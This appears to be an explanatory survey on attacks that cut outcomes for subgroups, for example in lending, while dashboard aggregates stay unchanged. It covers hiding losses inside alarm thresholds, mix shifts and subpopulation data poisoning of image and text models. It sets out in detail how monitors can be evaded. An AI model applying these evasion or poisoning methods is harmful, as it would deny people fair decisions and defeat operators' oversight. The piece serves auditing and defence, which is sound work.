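# Attacks that change outcomes for subgroups while overall monitoring figures stay the same

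## What do monitoring dashboards measure, and who might manipulate what they show?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use automated decision systems to determine who gets a loan, an interview or a follow-up scan. Such a system usually has a statistical model that turns a person's record into a score, and a rule that turns the score into a decision. Nobody can read every decision, so the operator watches a few summary figures on a dashboard. Most of these are aggregate statistics, which are computed over all cases together, such as the overall approval rate or accuracy.

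If one group of applicants loses approvals and another gains the same number, the total does not change. An aggregate-preserving manipulation exploits this by deliberately changing outcomes for some people while keeping the monitored aggregate statistics the same. The people who lose out form a subgroup, which means any subset of cases that can be picked out by recorded features or combinations of them, such as women under thirty in one postcode. Research on the problem is scattered across machine-learning security, fairness auditing and the engineering of monitoring systems. This section starts with the engineering, because whether a change is hidden depends on what someone measures.

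### From application to alarm

When a lender receives a loan application, for example, its system logs the inputs to the model (income, existing debts, length of employment), the score and the decision. Months or years later, the borrower repays or defaults, and the system adds that outcome, which engineers call the label or the ground truth, to the record. Software computes figures over a window such as a day or a month, compares each with a baseline from an earlier period, and raises an alarm for a person to investigate if the difference crosses a threshold.

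*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources on how organisations monitor models in live use. It divides the work into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. People choose the metrics mostly by hand, and set baselines and thresholds with some help from software. Detection and alerting are largely automated. At the analysis stage, people read logs and occasionally examine a particular subgroup. If they examine subgroups only after an alarm, and the alarms track only aggregates, then a change that leaves the aggregates the same gives nobody a reason to look.

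Outcome data is the weakest part of the pipeline. Fifteen of the 94 sources report problems with ground truth labels, which arrive late, never arrive, or can't be observed because someone acted on the prediction. The problem is severe in lending, since a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A lender's accuracy figure for this month therefore describes decisions made some time ago and relies on estimates for rejected applicants.

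Operators rely on substitutes, mainly checks for drift, which is a change over time in the distribution of inputs, outputs or the relation between them. They can detect changes in inputs or outputs without labels. Concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and true outcomes, is much harder to detect without them, and it is monitored in only two of the 94 sources. According to the review, a stable distribution does not guarantee that the model is still correct.

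### The usual figures

Performance figures come from the confusion matrix, which for a lender counts correct approvals (the borrower repays), wrong approvals (the borrower defaults), correct rejections and wrong rejections. The table lists the standard figures and two that compare groups.

| Figure | Calculation | Needs outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | all approvals ÷ all applications | No |
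| Accuracy | (correct approvals + correct rejections) ÷ all applications | Yes |
| Precision | correct approvals ÷ all approvals | Yes |
| Recall | correct approvals ÷ (correct approvals + wrong rejections) | Yes |
| Demographic parity gap | difference between two groups' approval rates | No |
| Disparate impact ratio | lower group's approval rate ÷ higher group's | No |

Precision is the share of approved borrowers who repay, and recall is the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, so a loan that defaults and a creditworthy applicant who is rejected count equally as errors. Accuracy doesn't change if errors shift from one kind to the other, or from one group of people to another.

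Computing the demographic parity gap and the disparate impact ratio requires only decisions and a record of each person's group. A lender with that record could compute both on the day it makes the decisions, before it knows the outcomes. Neither metric measures whether the decisions were right.

The difference between two groups' approval rates can also be within the accepted limit when their ratio is not, and vice versa. Suppose a lender approves 10% of one group and 7% of another. The difference is 3 percentage points, well within the limit of 0.1 (10 points) that Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, describes as a common research convention. But the ratio is 0.7, below the usual threshold of 0.8. If the approval rates are 90% and 75%, the difference is 15 points, which exceeds the limit, but the ratio is 0.83, which meets the threshold.

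Less obviously, the ratio also depends on which decision it counts. In the two lending data sets that Narla examined, the models predict default, so a high rate of positive predictions is bad for a group. If a model flags 5% of one group and 10% of another as likely defaulters, and the lender rejects everyone flagged, the same decisions give a ratio of 0.5 for flags and about 0.95 for approvals. Both comparisons here always use the favourable decision.

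The 0.8 threshold comes from a US hiring guideline, the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). Under it, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Narla points out that US credit law does not adopt this rule, so being above or below 0.8 does not by itself determine whether a lender has complied with credit law.

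The guideline's standing has weakened even in employment. The law firm NT Lakis reported that the Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that the disparate impact framework behind the guideline is inconsistent with the main employment discrimination statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the federal agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the commission had not issued a final rule when the article appeared. Researchers still use 0.8 as a convention.

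### What organisations track

In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, the properties monitored most often are operational performance (response times, error rates, cost), input drift, safety and prediction drift. Data quality and predictive performance also get substantial attention, while fairness and bias get less. The most common detection methods are threshold checks, distance measures between distributions and rule-based checks. Few sources describe detection at the level of subgroups, and investigating subgroups after an alarm is rarer than simply reading logs.

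Only four sources in the review report gaps in "responsible AI" monitoring, a heading that includes fairness, as a challenge, while seventeen offer something that addresses part of it. The review suggests that this difference may reflect narrow scope rather than a nearly solved problem, and it lists practitioner adoption among the open problems. Tools are available, but someone has to turn them on and supply the groups. Narla gives the example of Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which recomputes bias metrics on each scheduled window of live data and alerts the operator when a window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range.

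*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, had similar findings. It covered 91 practitioners, of whom 77% monitor their production systems. For model performance, they rely on accuracy, precision, recall, confusion matrices and simple thresholds. They monitor fairness far less often than performance, drift or response time. They are still interested in fairness, since fairness and bias drew 8% of the choices when participants named their monitoring priorities, compared with 12% for model performance. One participant attributed the difficulty of monitoring fairness to a lack of balanced ground truth across subgroups, which makes it hard to compare error rates but not approval rates.

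Both studies have limited samples. Two thirds of the survey's participants worked in teams of ten or fewer, and more than a third lived in Pakistan, so a large bank with a model risk department may well do better. The review covers 37 academic sources and 57 non-academic ones. Of these 94, 39 are websites for monitoring tools, so the review partly reflects what vendors advertise. There is also little evidence that the approaches and tools work. Of the 78 sources that present one, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine report testing in live production.

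### Who might manipulate the figures

What a manipulator can touch largely determines which figures that person has to keep still.

An outsider who contributes training data has the least access. Training records pass through many parties, including brokers, data vendors and customers, and anyone who controls some of the records can tamper with them (data poisoning) without access to the model or its logs. The attacker has to keep up the accuracy that developers measure before release, because they won't release a model that tests badly. The altered records remain in the training data, where the operator could still find them.

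A supplier of a model or component controls what the buyer installs, and could build in a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. The supplier needs the buyer's acceptance tests, and later the dashboard, to show normal results. Narla lists a vendor swapping the algorithm among the ordinary events that can change a system's fairness after launch, so a new version need not arouse suspicion. But a buyer with good logs still has the old version's decisions on past applications, which the supplier cannot change.

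Insiders who can change the deployed system can alter the decision rule directly, without tampering with data or planting hidden patterns. To avoid detection, they have to keep the figures that trigger alarms within their usual range. If they can also edit the logs or the monitor's settings, no figure computed from them is reliable, and any check has to start from a copy that someone else keeps. Many organisations seem poorly placed to separate control in this way. Thirty of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues report organisational and skill gaps, a category that includes unclear responsibilities and siloed ownership of monitoring.

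Outsiders, suppliers and insiders change outcomes while keeping the monitoring figures the same, but a dishonest organisation under audit does the opposite. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes three parties to such an audit. The auditee owns the model and the full data, and the auditor computes the fairness figure from the part of the data that the auditee discloses. A supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator, can demand the full data and check whether the disclosed part represents it. A dishonest auditee wants to keep making the same decisions while the auditor's figure meets the threshold and the disclosed data still look like an ordinary sample.

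These positions can overlap. A supplier that hosts its own model can change it after deployment as easily as an insider could, and may also answer the auditor's questions.

### Accident and intent

Most uneven performance is probably unintentional. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) list the usual causes in medicine: changes in the patient population, new hospital equipment and changes in clinical practice. They note that average performance can hide a decline in particular groups of patients. Narla outlines a similar scenario in lending. A credit model passes a fairness audit at launch. Six months later, the lender has retrained the model or serves a different regional mix of applicants. Accuracy on the dashboard has held steady, but the demographic parity gap has grown past the level that would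 have blocked deployment. The lender gets no alert because it doesn't measure the gap continuously.

A dashboard of aggregates can also miss accidents, but it helps the operator that their causes are unrelated to the choice of figures on the dashboard. An influx of applicants from another region will often change several things at once, such as the spread of incomes, the share of blank fields and the average score. A monitor that tracks a handful of these has a fair chance of registering a change in one of them, even if nobody had this particular failure in mind. Engineers also set thresholds to allow for ordinary variation, and keep them loose enough to avoid overwhelming staff with false alarms (15 of the review's 94 sources report problems with alert quality and threshold setting).

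A monitor is less likely to catch a manipulator who knows what it measures than an accidental fault. Suppose it computes ten figures and raises an alarm when any of them moves by more than its tolerance. Very many different changes to the system would keep all ten within tolerance, because ten numbers cannot determine thousands of individual decisions. An accident would go undetected only if it happened to be one of those changes, whereas a manipulator who knows the ten figures can search for a change that stays within tolerance and achieves their goal. A detection rate measured on past incidents or simulated drift is therefore a poor guide to the detection rate against an adversary.

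Adding another figure to a dashboard may not help much unless manipulators can't achieve their goal without changing it. Cutting a group's approvals while the number of applicants stays the same always lowers that group's approval rate, but it doesn't have to change another measure of overall performance.

In Lafargue and colleagues' account, a dishonest auditee adapts in this way, choosing its approach according to the check that the supervisory authority uses. They find conditions under which altered samples go undetected. Their precedent is Volkswagen, which engineered cars to detect an emissions test and comply while it lasted.

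A widened gap between groups looks the same in the figures whether it came from a new regional mix or from an employee with a grudge. Finding out whether the change was deliberate takes other evidence, such as records of who changed what and when. But the operator has to notice the gap first, and a lender that watches only its overall approval rate and accuracy could miss it, because those figures put almost no limit on how approvals are divided between groups.

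## How can outcomes change while every overall figure stays the same?

An overall rate is an average of the group rates, with each group weighted by its share of the cases. Suppose applicants fall into k groups, where w is a group's share of all applications and r is the rate at which the lender approves that group. The overall approval rate R is then

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

If the shares stay fixed, the change in R is the weighted sum of the changes in the group rates, so R stays the same whenever that sum is zero. For example, if group A makes up 80% of applications and group B 20%, a fall of 20 percentage points in B's rate lowers R by 4 points, and a rise of 5 points in A's rate raises it by 4.

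The identity also holds for accuracy and for the whole confusion matrix. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) notes that the population's matrix is the share-weighted average of the group matrices if every person belongs to exactly one group. Women and people under thirty overlap, for example, so their rates don't average out to the overall rate. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the same weighted sum to find the most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint. They use the freedom to move errors between groups to make a classifier fairer, but a manipulator can use it to make one less fair.

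### The lender's figures before and after

A lender decides 10,000 applications a month, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Half the applicants in each group are creditworthy. Before someone changes the system, the lender approves half of each group and gets 80% of its decisions right in both.

| | Correct approvals | Wrong rejections | Wrong approvals | Correct rejections | Approval rate | Accuracy |
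|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 3,200 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 | 50% | 80% |
| B, before | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 50% | 80% |
| All, before | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 50% | 80% |
| A, after | 3,500 | 500 | 900 | 3,100 | 55% | 82.5% |
| B, after | 500 | 500 | 100 | 900 | 30% | 70% |
| All, after | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 50% | 80% |

The two rows for all applicants are identical, so every figure that depends only on those four counts is identical too. Precision, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) are all 80% before and after. One in five approved borrowers still defaults, so if the loans are similar in size, the lender's losses don't change either.

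Group B has lost 400 of its 1,000 approvals. The disparate impact ratio has dropped from 1 to 0.55 (30% divided by 55%), and the demographic parity gap has grown from 0 to 25 points. A creditworthy group B applicant's chance of a loan has fallen from 80% to 50%. But B's precision has risen from 80% to 83%, because 500 of its 600 approved borrowers repay. A lender that broke down only precision by group would conclude that the model had become slightly better for B.

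The totals match because B lost 300 correct approvals and 100 wrong ones, and A gained the same number of each.

### Counting the unseen directions

With k groups of fixed size, keeping the overall rate constant puts one equation on the k group rates. This leaves k − 1 independent directions in which the group rates can change without changing the overall rate. With two groups, where A is four times the size of B, there is one such direction, in which A gains one point for every four that B loses. With ten groups there are nine. Monitoring an additional figure removes one direction, but only if that figure can't be calculated from those already monitored.

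Many standard figures fail that condition. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) lists the confusion matrices of two groups as eight numbers and shows that most common definitions of group fairness are simple functions of those numbers. It treats the size of each group and the number of creditworthy members in it as known. This imposes four constraints and leaves four numbers free to vary: the correct and wrong approvals in each group. The table shows how many remain free as the lender adds figures to its dashboard.

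| Figure added to the dashboard | Unseen directions left |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Overall approval rate | 3 |
| Overall accuracy | 2 |
| Overall precision, recall and F1 | 2 |
| Group B's approval rate | 1 |
| Group B's accuracy | 0 |

Once the lender knows how many applicants were creditworthy, it can work out the entire overall confusion matrix from its overall approval rate and accuracy. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated from that matrix, so they add no information. Outcomes can still change in two ways without affecting any of these figures, because both correct and wrong approvals can be moved from B to A. The manipulation above makes 300 transfers of one kind and 100 of the other.

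Monitoring B's approval rate as well would expose that manipulation, but it would miss another. Suppose the system starts rejecting 300 creditworthy applicants in B and approving 300 who will default, and makes the opposite changes in A. Both groups still have a 50% approval rate, so the demographic parity gap is zero, and the overall confusion matrix hasn't changed. But B now has 500 correct approvals, 500 wrong rejections, 500 wrong approvals and 500 correct rejections, so its creditworthy applicants are no more likely to be approved than those who will default.

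Tracking both approval rate and accuracy for B reveals any shift in outcomes between A and B, but it can miss shifts between subgroups inside B or between subgroups that cut across both groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) describes a classifier that approves half of men, half of women, half of Black applicants and half of white applicants, yet treats combinations of sex and race as unequally as possible. If the four combinations are equally large, it could approve all Black men, all white women and nobody else. The overall rate, the rate for women and the rate for Black applicants place three independent constraints on the approval rates of the four combinations. That leaves one direction in which those four rates can change without changing the tracked figures, and this classifier is at the extreme of that direction. Subgroup tests are meant to find such combinations.

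Averages and spreads of scores have the same weakness. *Persistence Norms and the Datasaurus* (2023) uses a family of data sets that Matejka and Fitzmaurice published in 2017. The data sets have the same two means, two standard deviations and correlation, but their scatterplots look nothing alike, and one is a drawing of a dinosaur.

### Losses that disappear in the noise

If the harmed group is small enough, an attack can avoid triggering an alarm without raising approvals for anyone else. Different people apply each month, so the overall approval rate varies by chance, and the alarm threshold has to allow for this. With an approval rate of 50% and n applications, the standard deviation of the monthly rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n), which is 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 applications. A common convention in quality control sets the limits three standard deviations either side of the baseline,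 which here gives a threshold of 1.5 points and limits of 48.5% and 51.5%.

If a group with share w loses d points and no other group changes, the overall rate falls by w × d. The expected rate reaches the alarm threshold T when

d = T ÷ w

At that point the chance of an alarm in any one month is about even, since random variation is as likely to push the rate up as down. A cautious manipulator might limit the expected fall in the overall rate to one standard deviation, 0.5 points, which lowers the chance of an alarm to about 2% a month. The subgroup's rate can then fall by at most 0.5 ÷ w points.

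| Group's share | Applications a month | Fall with even odds of an alarm | Fall with a 2% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 15 points | 5 points |
| 5% | 500 | 30 points | 10 points |
| 3% | 300 | 50 points (every approval) | 17 points |
| 1% | 100 | out of reach | 50 points (every approval) |

If a lender rejected every applicant from a group with 100 applicants a month, its overall approval rate would fall from 50% to 49.5%. This example assumes that the lender knows its baseline exactly and looks at each month separately. A shortfall that lasts more than a month is easier to find.

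Group B is too large for this method to work under a 1.5-point threshold. Cutting its approval rate to 30% without raising A's would lower the overall rate to 46%, eight standard deviations below the baseline. But the manipulator can combine the two methods. If A's rate rises by 4.4 points instead of 5, the overall rate falls by only 0.5 points. If someone had set the threshold by hand at 5 points, the whole cut would fit inside it without any rise in A's rate.

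With more applications, monitoring can detect a smaller percentage-point fall in a group's approval rate, but the number of lost approvals it can miss grows. At a million applications a month, three standard deviations come to 0.15 points, and the fall that has an even chance of being detected for a group with a 20% share shrinks from 7.5 points to 0.75. The hidden loss still grows from 150 approvals a month to 1,500, because random variation in a count grows with the square root of the volume.

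Formal procedures can leave even more room for manipulation. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes steps for a lender to follow when its Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic drops. This statistic measures how well a credit score separates borrowers who repay from those who default, and equals the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. The lender resamples the data to get a 95% interval for the percentage drop, and investigates causes only if the entire interval lies beyond its threshold. A drop that is statistically significant but within the threshold gets no further analysis. This is a reasonable way for a business with many models to avoid investigating noise, but it also means that a manipulator can cause a drop as large as the threshold, plus some of the sampling error, without triggering an investigation.

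### When the mix of applicants moves

If each group's share of applicants is fixed and one group's approval rate falls, either another group's rate must rise or the overall rate falls. But when the shares shift toward groups with higher approval rates, the rate can fall in every group while the overall rate stays the same.

Suppose the lender normally gets 5,000 applications from people with higher incomes and approves 70% of them, and gets 5,000 from people with lower incomes and approves 30%. Its overall approval rate is 50%. An advertising campaign then changes the mix to 6,000 and 4,000. At the old group rates, the overall rate would rise to 54%. If someone cuts the rate for lower-income applicants from 30% to 20% in the same month, the overall rate stays at exactly 50%, even though no group's rate has gone up. Cutting the two groups' rates to 65% and 27.5% also gives 50%.

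That last case is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in a whole population disappears or reverses within its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives a real example that also involves change over time. The average verbal score on the SAT, a US college admission test, rose from 501 in 1992 to 516 in 2002, while the average fell in every band of school grades, including from 619 to 607 among A+ students. This happened without any manipulation, because schools had become more generous with grades. The best students in each band moved up to the next, which lowered the average of both the band they left and the band they joined.

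The SAT case also shows that when people can move between groups, a fall within every group does not prove that anyone is worse off. A lender that defines groups by something it calculates itself, such as a risk band, could therefore raise a false alarm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed full reversals. It also cites a proof that some choice of group sizes produces a reversal unless every group rate on one side of the comparison is higher than every group rate on the other. The 3% figure does not apply to a manipulator who can influence who applies or who waits for a favourable month, because the resulting tables are not random.

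Demographers have long separated the two effects. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) traces the method to Evelyn Kitagawa, whose decomposition still appears in demography textbooks. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) applies a similar split to business metrics such as conversion rates. For each group, the share effect is the change in its share multiplied by the difference between its old rate and the old overall rate. The rate effect is the change in the group's rate multiplied by its new share. When the lender in the example cuts only lower-income approvals, the share effects add up to +4 points and the rate effects to −4, so they cancel out in the overall rate, but a dashboard that showed them separately would reveal the cut.

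Mix also affects measures of a model's quality. Wang notes that a change in a lender's products or sales channels can move the KS statistic even when the model ranks borrowers as well as before. Before attributing a drop in the statistic to the model, Wang reweights the earlier data to match the new mix. But this procedure starts only after the statistic has dropped, so a favourable change in mix that offsets a real decline in the model's performance would never trigger it.

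### What balance costs the manipulator

A manipulator can easily hold the approval rate steady by approving one more person in A for each extra rejection in B. Holding accuracy steady as well is much harder. In the lender example, 75% of the 400 people newly approved in A would have to repay, to match the rate among the 400 in B who lose their loans. Of the 4,000 people in A whom the lender used to reject, only 800, or 20%, were creditworthy. If the manipulator picked both sets of 400 at random, overall accuracy would fall from 80% to 75.2%, and the share of approved borrowers who default would rise from 20% to 24.8%. Choosing applicants just below the cut-off would do better than chance, but reaching 75% probably requires information that the old model did not use. Until the defaults come in, though, the manipulator only has to keep the number of approvals the same.

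An improvement in the model can offset the harm instead. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, found a case of this in hospital records, with no manipulator involved. They trained models to predict which emergency patients would need admission, and had each model flag the 20% of visits with the highest risk. One model was simply retrained on the old inputs, while the other also used laboratory results, which about 83% of patients had when the prediction was made.

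Adding the laboratory data raised the share of all admitted patients that the list caught from 35.9% to 38.4%, and raised its precision from 80.2% to 85.8%. But among admitted patients who had no laboratory results, the catch rate fell from 18.8% to 4.2%. The overall rate still rose because these patients were only about 8.5% of those admitted, and the catch rate for the other 91.5% rose by 4.1 points. Most of the loss arose because the model had learned that untested patients were probably at lower risk. The researchers found nearly the same loss at a second hospital.

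The overall improvement did not require harming untested patients. When Siddappa and colleagues gave untested patients the same share of alerts as under the ordinary retrain, the catch rate for that group returned to 18.7%, and the list still caught 38.1% of admitted patients overall. Someone who wanted to harm a group could hide it well in an update like this, because the headline figures go up.

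When someone drops off a list of fixed length, that also makes room for someone else. Similarly, when someone falls in a ranking, others move up. *Credit Scores* (2024) compares a new credit-scoring model with a conventional score by each consumer's percentile rank. The average rank is fixed by construction, but low-income consumers who don't default gain about 6 percentiles and those who do default lose about 7. This change mostly rewards people who repay, but the average would also stay the same if it punished them.

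Each independent figure the operator adds makes a manipulator's search harder. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that requiring a model to match on several metrics instead of one cut the share of individual decisions that a motivated developer could reverse from 38.4% to 22.9% in a criminal-justice data set. Compensation also doubles the number of people affected. Taking 400 approvals from B and giving 400 to A changes at least 800 decisions, and anyone who ran the old and new models on the same applicants could measure these changes as a flip rate.

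Harming only a very small group avoids these drawbacks, because it needs no beneficiaries and changes few decisions. Breaking the figures down by group may not reveal the harm. Dolin and colleagues, who discuss searching for the subgroup whose results have changed most, would set a minimum subgroup size in advance on clinical grounds. Some minimum is hard to avoid, since rates for a handful of people vary widely by chance, but a manipulator who knows the minimum can target a smaller group.

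## What can poisoned training data do to one group while overall accuracy holds?

An outsider who tampers with training data can influence which people the model gets wrong. In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker tries to increase errors only within a chosen subgroup.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, introduced the attack and two measures of its effect. Both compare a model trained on poisoned data with one trained on clean data, using test cases that neither has seen. Target damage is the rise in the error rate within the chosen subgroup. Collateral damage is the rise in the error rate among everyone else, which the attacker tries to keep near zero. If the subgroup makes up a share w of all cases, then

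fall in overall accuracy = w × target damage + (1 − w) × collateral damage

An attack on a single input, such as one applicant's file, hardly changes any aggregate statistic, but it affects only that input, which the attacker has to know in advance. An attack on overall accuracy harms people indiscriminately, and developers see it in the first figure they check. Subpopulation poisoning falls between the two, because it affects future members of a subgroup whom the attacker has never seen, yet barely lowers overall accuracy if the subgroup is small.

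Group B in the lender example is rather large for an attack meant to leave overall accuracy unchanged. A 10-point drop in accuracy for B would by itself lower overall accuracy by 2 points, or five standard deviations of the monthly figure. False records about B are unlikely to make the model more accurate for A, so the attacker would have to rely on an unrelated improvement to offset the loss.

### The first experiments

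Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on census records, small photographs of objects (the CIFAR-10 data set), photographs of faces and film reviews. The attacker could only add training records, and could not see the model's parameters, its actual training data or the cases it would later classify. The attacker had a separate sample from the same population and enough computing power to train a similar model, and in most experiments also knew the model's architecture.

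Adding 126 poisoned images to CIFAR-10, about 0.5% of the training set, produced a 74% error rate in one subpopulation, while accuracy on other images stayed similar to that of a model trained on clean data. Adding 29 poisoned images to the face data, about 0.4% of the training set, raised one subpopulation's error rate by 50 percentage points.

Both figures are for the worst-hit of 100 groups of similar images, clustered by software. Across the five worst-hit clusters, with one false record for each real one, target damage in the larger models averaged 62 points on CIFAR-10, 39 on faces and 13 on film reviews. The damage also depended on what the attacker knew. When the researchers used a different architecture to find the CIFAR-10 clusters, the average fell to 16 points.

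Collateral damage in the same three tests averaged 1.3, 2.9 and 0.5 points. Because it affects nearly everyone, it can lower overall accuracy more than the target damage does. If a group that makes up 1% of the population suffers 74 points of target damage, overall accuracy falls by 0.7 points, and 1.3 points of collateral damage lowers it by about another 1.3. A developer with a clean model for comparison might well notice the total loss of 2 points, but one who has only ever had the contaminated data doesn't know what accuracy to expect.

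The experiments also used correctly labelled test cases, which developers may not have. Developers often draw their test and training sets from the same pool of records, so if the pool already contains false records, some of the test labels will be false too. Suppose there are two possible labels and two thirds of a group's records carry the wrong one. A model that got every member of the group wrong would score 67% on that group, while a perfect model would score 33%. Even a breakdown of accuracy by group would then make the poisoned model look better.

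Poisoning did less damage to groups that an operator would recognise than to clusters. In the census data, with two false records for each real one, the five worst-hit groups defined by education, race and gender lost an average of 19.5 points of accuracy, compared with 36.7 points for the five worst-hit clusters. Accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. Clusters are also harder to monitor because they need not match any category the operator records, so a cluster's losses may be spread over several categories, with only a small fall in each.

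### Can the developer clean the data?

Jagielski and colleagues proved that no automatic defence can rule out the attack for one class of learning methods. They assume that there are only two labels, that the population divides into k non-overlapping subpopulations, and that the method is given each case's subpopulation. They also assume that the method is locally dependent, meaning that its prediction for a subpopulation depends only on the training labels from that subpopulation. Such a method minimises errors by predicting the majority label in each subpopulation.

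If a subpopulation contains equal numbers of similar records with opposite labels, nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. When a training set of n records is divided into k subpopulations, the smallest has at most n ÷ k records. By the theorem, some attack that adds at most n ÷ k records therefore leaves the method with less than an even chance of learning the model it would have learned from clean data. Far fewer records are enough when one subpopulation is much smaller than the rest. In the researchers' example, with 1,000 records, five subpopulations and a smallest share of 1%, the bound drops from 200 added records to 20, which are enough with a probability of 99.3%.

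The assumption of local dependence fits mixture models, linear models with more parameters than they need, and nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the labels of the most similar training cases. The evidence for neural networks is only suggestive. Many real models also use similar cases from outside the group, and in these experiments no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with two false records for each real one.

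The theorem also covers only defences that work from the data alone. A lender that checks a sample of repayment histories against bank records has outside information that can show which labels are genuine. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a diverse and carefully annotated validation set for this purpose, though whoever assembles it has to know which subpopulations might be attacked.

They also tested five existing data-cleaning methods, with mixed results. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly discards the records that the model fits worst. On the face data, with two false records for each real one, TRIM cut target damage from 48 points to about zero in one cluster and from 31 to 6 in another, but damage rose from 24 to 26 in a third. A small synthetic example suggests this happens because the model fits the false records better once they outnumber the real ones in a group, so TRIM discards the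 real ones. The researchers told TRIM exactly how many records to remove, which gave the defence an advantage.

Another method, activation clustering, looks for unusual clumps in a model's internal representation of its training data. In the face data, it flagged 25.7% of the training set, including every poisoned record and many genuine ones. After the researchers deleted everything it had flagged, target damage fell only from 22 points to 19 and errors elsewhere rose by 3.8 points, so it failed as an automatic filter. It would still have helped people checking records by hand, who could have found every poisoned record by searching about a quarter of the data. It would have been less useful on film reviews, where it found fewer than half of the poisoned records.

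Clean training data does not guarantee a sound model if the infrastructure used for training is compromised. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *(A)iSpy* that such a compromise can make a model misclassify 96% to 100% of a chosen cluster while accuracy elsewhere falls by only 0.3 to 0.7 points. Inspecting the stored data may not reveal the attack. Testing the finished model on correctly labelled cases from that cluster would expose the errors, as would retraining it on independent machines and comparing the two models' decisions.

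### Why is the reported success on text so much lower?

*BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) describes the attack as weak. It puts the success rate on text at around 26%, even with a poisoning ratio of 50%, and notes that fairness metrics on a test set easily expose the attack.

Much of the gap between the 26% and the 74% on CIFAR-10 comes from comparing text with images. If a ratio of 50% means that half of the group's records carry false labels, the matching test by Jagielski and colleagues is the one with equal numbers of false and real records. In that test, target damage was 20 points in the worst-hit cluster of film reviews, close to the 26%. The two measures differ slightly, since attack success rate counts how often the model gives the output the attacker wants, while target damage counts additional errors of any kind.

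The effect of an attack also depends on which group it targets. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from the most vulnerable of 100 clusters, whereas Xue and colleagues consider comments about particular religious groups. An attacker with a grievance against one group can't switch to a more vulnerable one.

The amount of poisoned data also has a large effect on text. With two false film reviews for each real one, target damage in the worst-hit cluster rose from 20 points to 51. With one false review for every two real ones, it was 5. This fits the theory of local dependence, in which a group's predictions flip once false labels become the majority.

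### Which groups and models are most vulnerable?

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities. They defined groups by recorded features, and the attacker changed labels on existing records instead of adding new ones. When two thirds of a group's records had false labels, average damage to that group was higher in the largest models than in the smallest, by 89% for census records, 45% for comments and 22% for photographs.

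Their explanation is that larger models have enough capacity to learn a separate rule for a small group, whereas smaller models have to treat the group much like its neighbours. They also extended the impossibility result from the smallest subpopulation to any subpopulation. Their definition allows for partly local methods, but the proof covers only completely local ones.

In the comments and photographs, vulnerability varied with the size of the group:

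- The smallest groups were hard to poison, with average target damage of 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs. The model had too few examples to learn a false rule that carried over to new cases.
- In mid-sized groups, the size of the model mattered most. For one group of 314 comments, non-toxic ones that mentioned Buddhists, target damage was 2 points in the smallest language model and 82 points in a larger one.
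- Large groups suffered about equally in all models, because the false records made up a substantial part of the whole training set.

A group with very few training records may be too small for poisoning to work on it, which would limit what an attacker can gain by choosing a group too small to appear on the monitoring dashboard. The groups most at risk are probably slightly larger, with enough records for the model to learn a separate rule but too small a share of the data to affect overall accuracy. All of these models were small even by 2024 standards, and the trend may not continue in much larger ones.

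Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, found no strong relation between a group's size and its vulnerability. They used linear models, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, and counted how many records they had to add to make a model misclassify half of a group. Gupta and colleagues instead fixed the proportion of false labels and measured the damage. Both findings can be true because they concern different models and different definitions of vulnerability.

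A group's accuracy under the clean model also did not predict how many false records the attack needed. In one synthetic data set, two groups were similar in size, lay about equally far from the decision boundary and were classified with perfect accuracy, but poisoning one took twice as many false records as poisoning the other.

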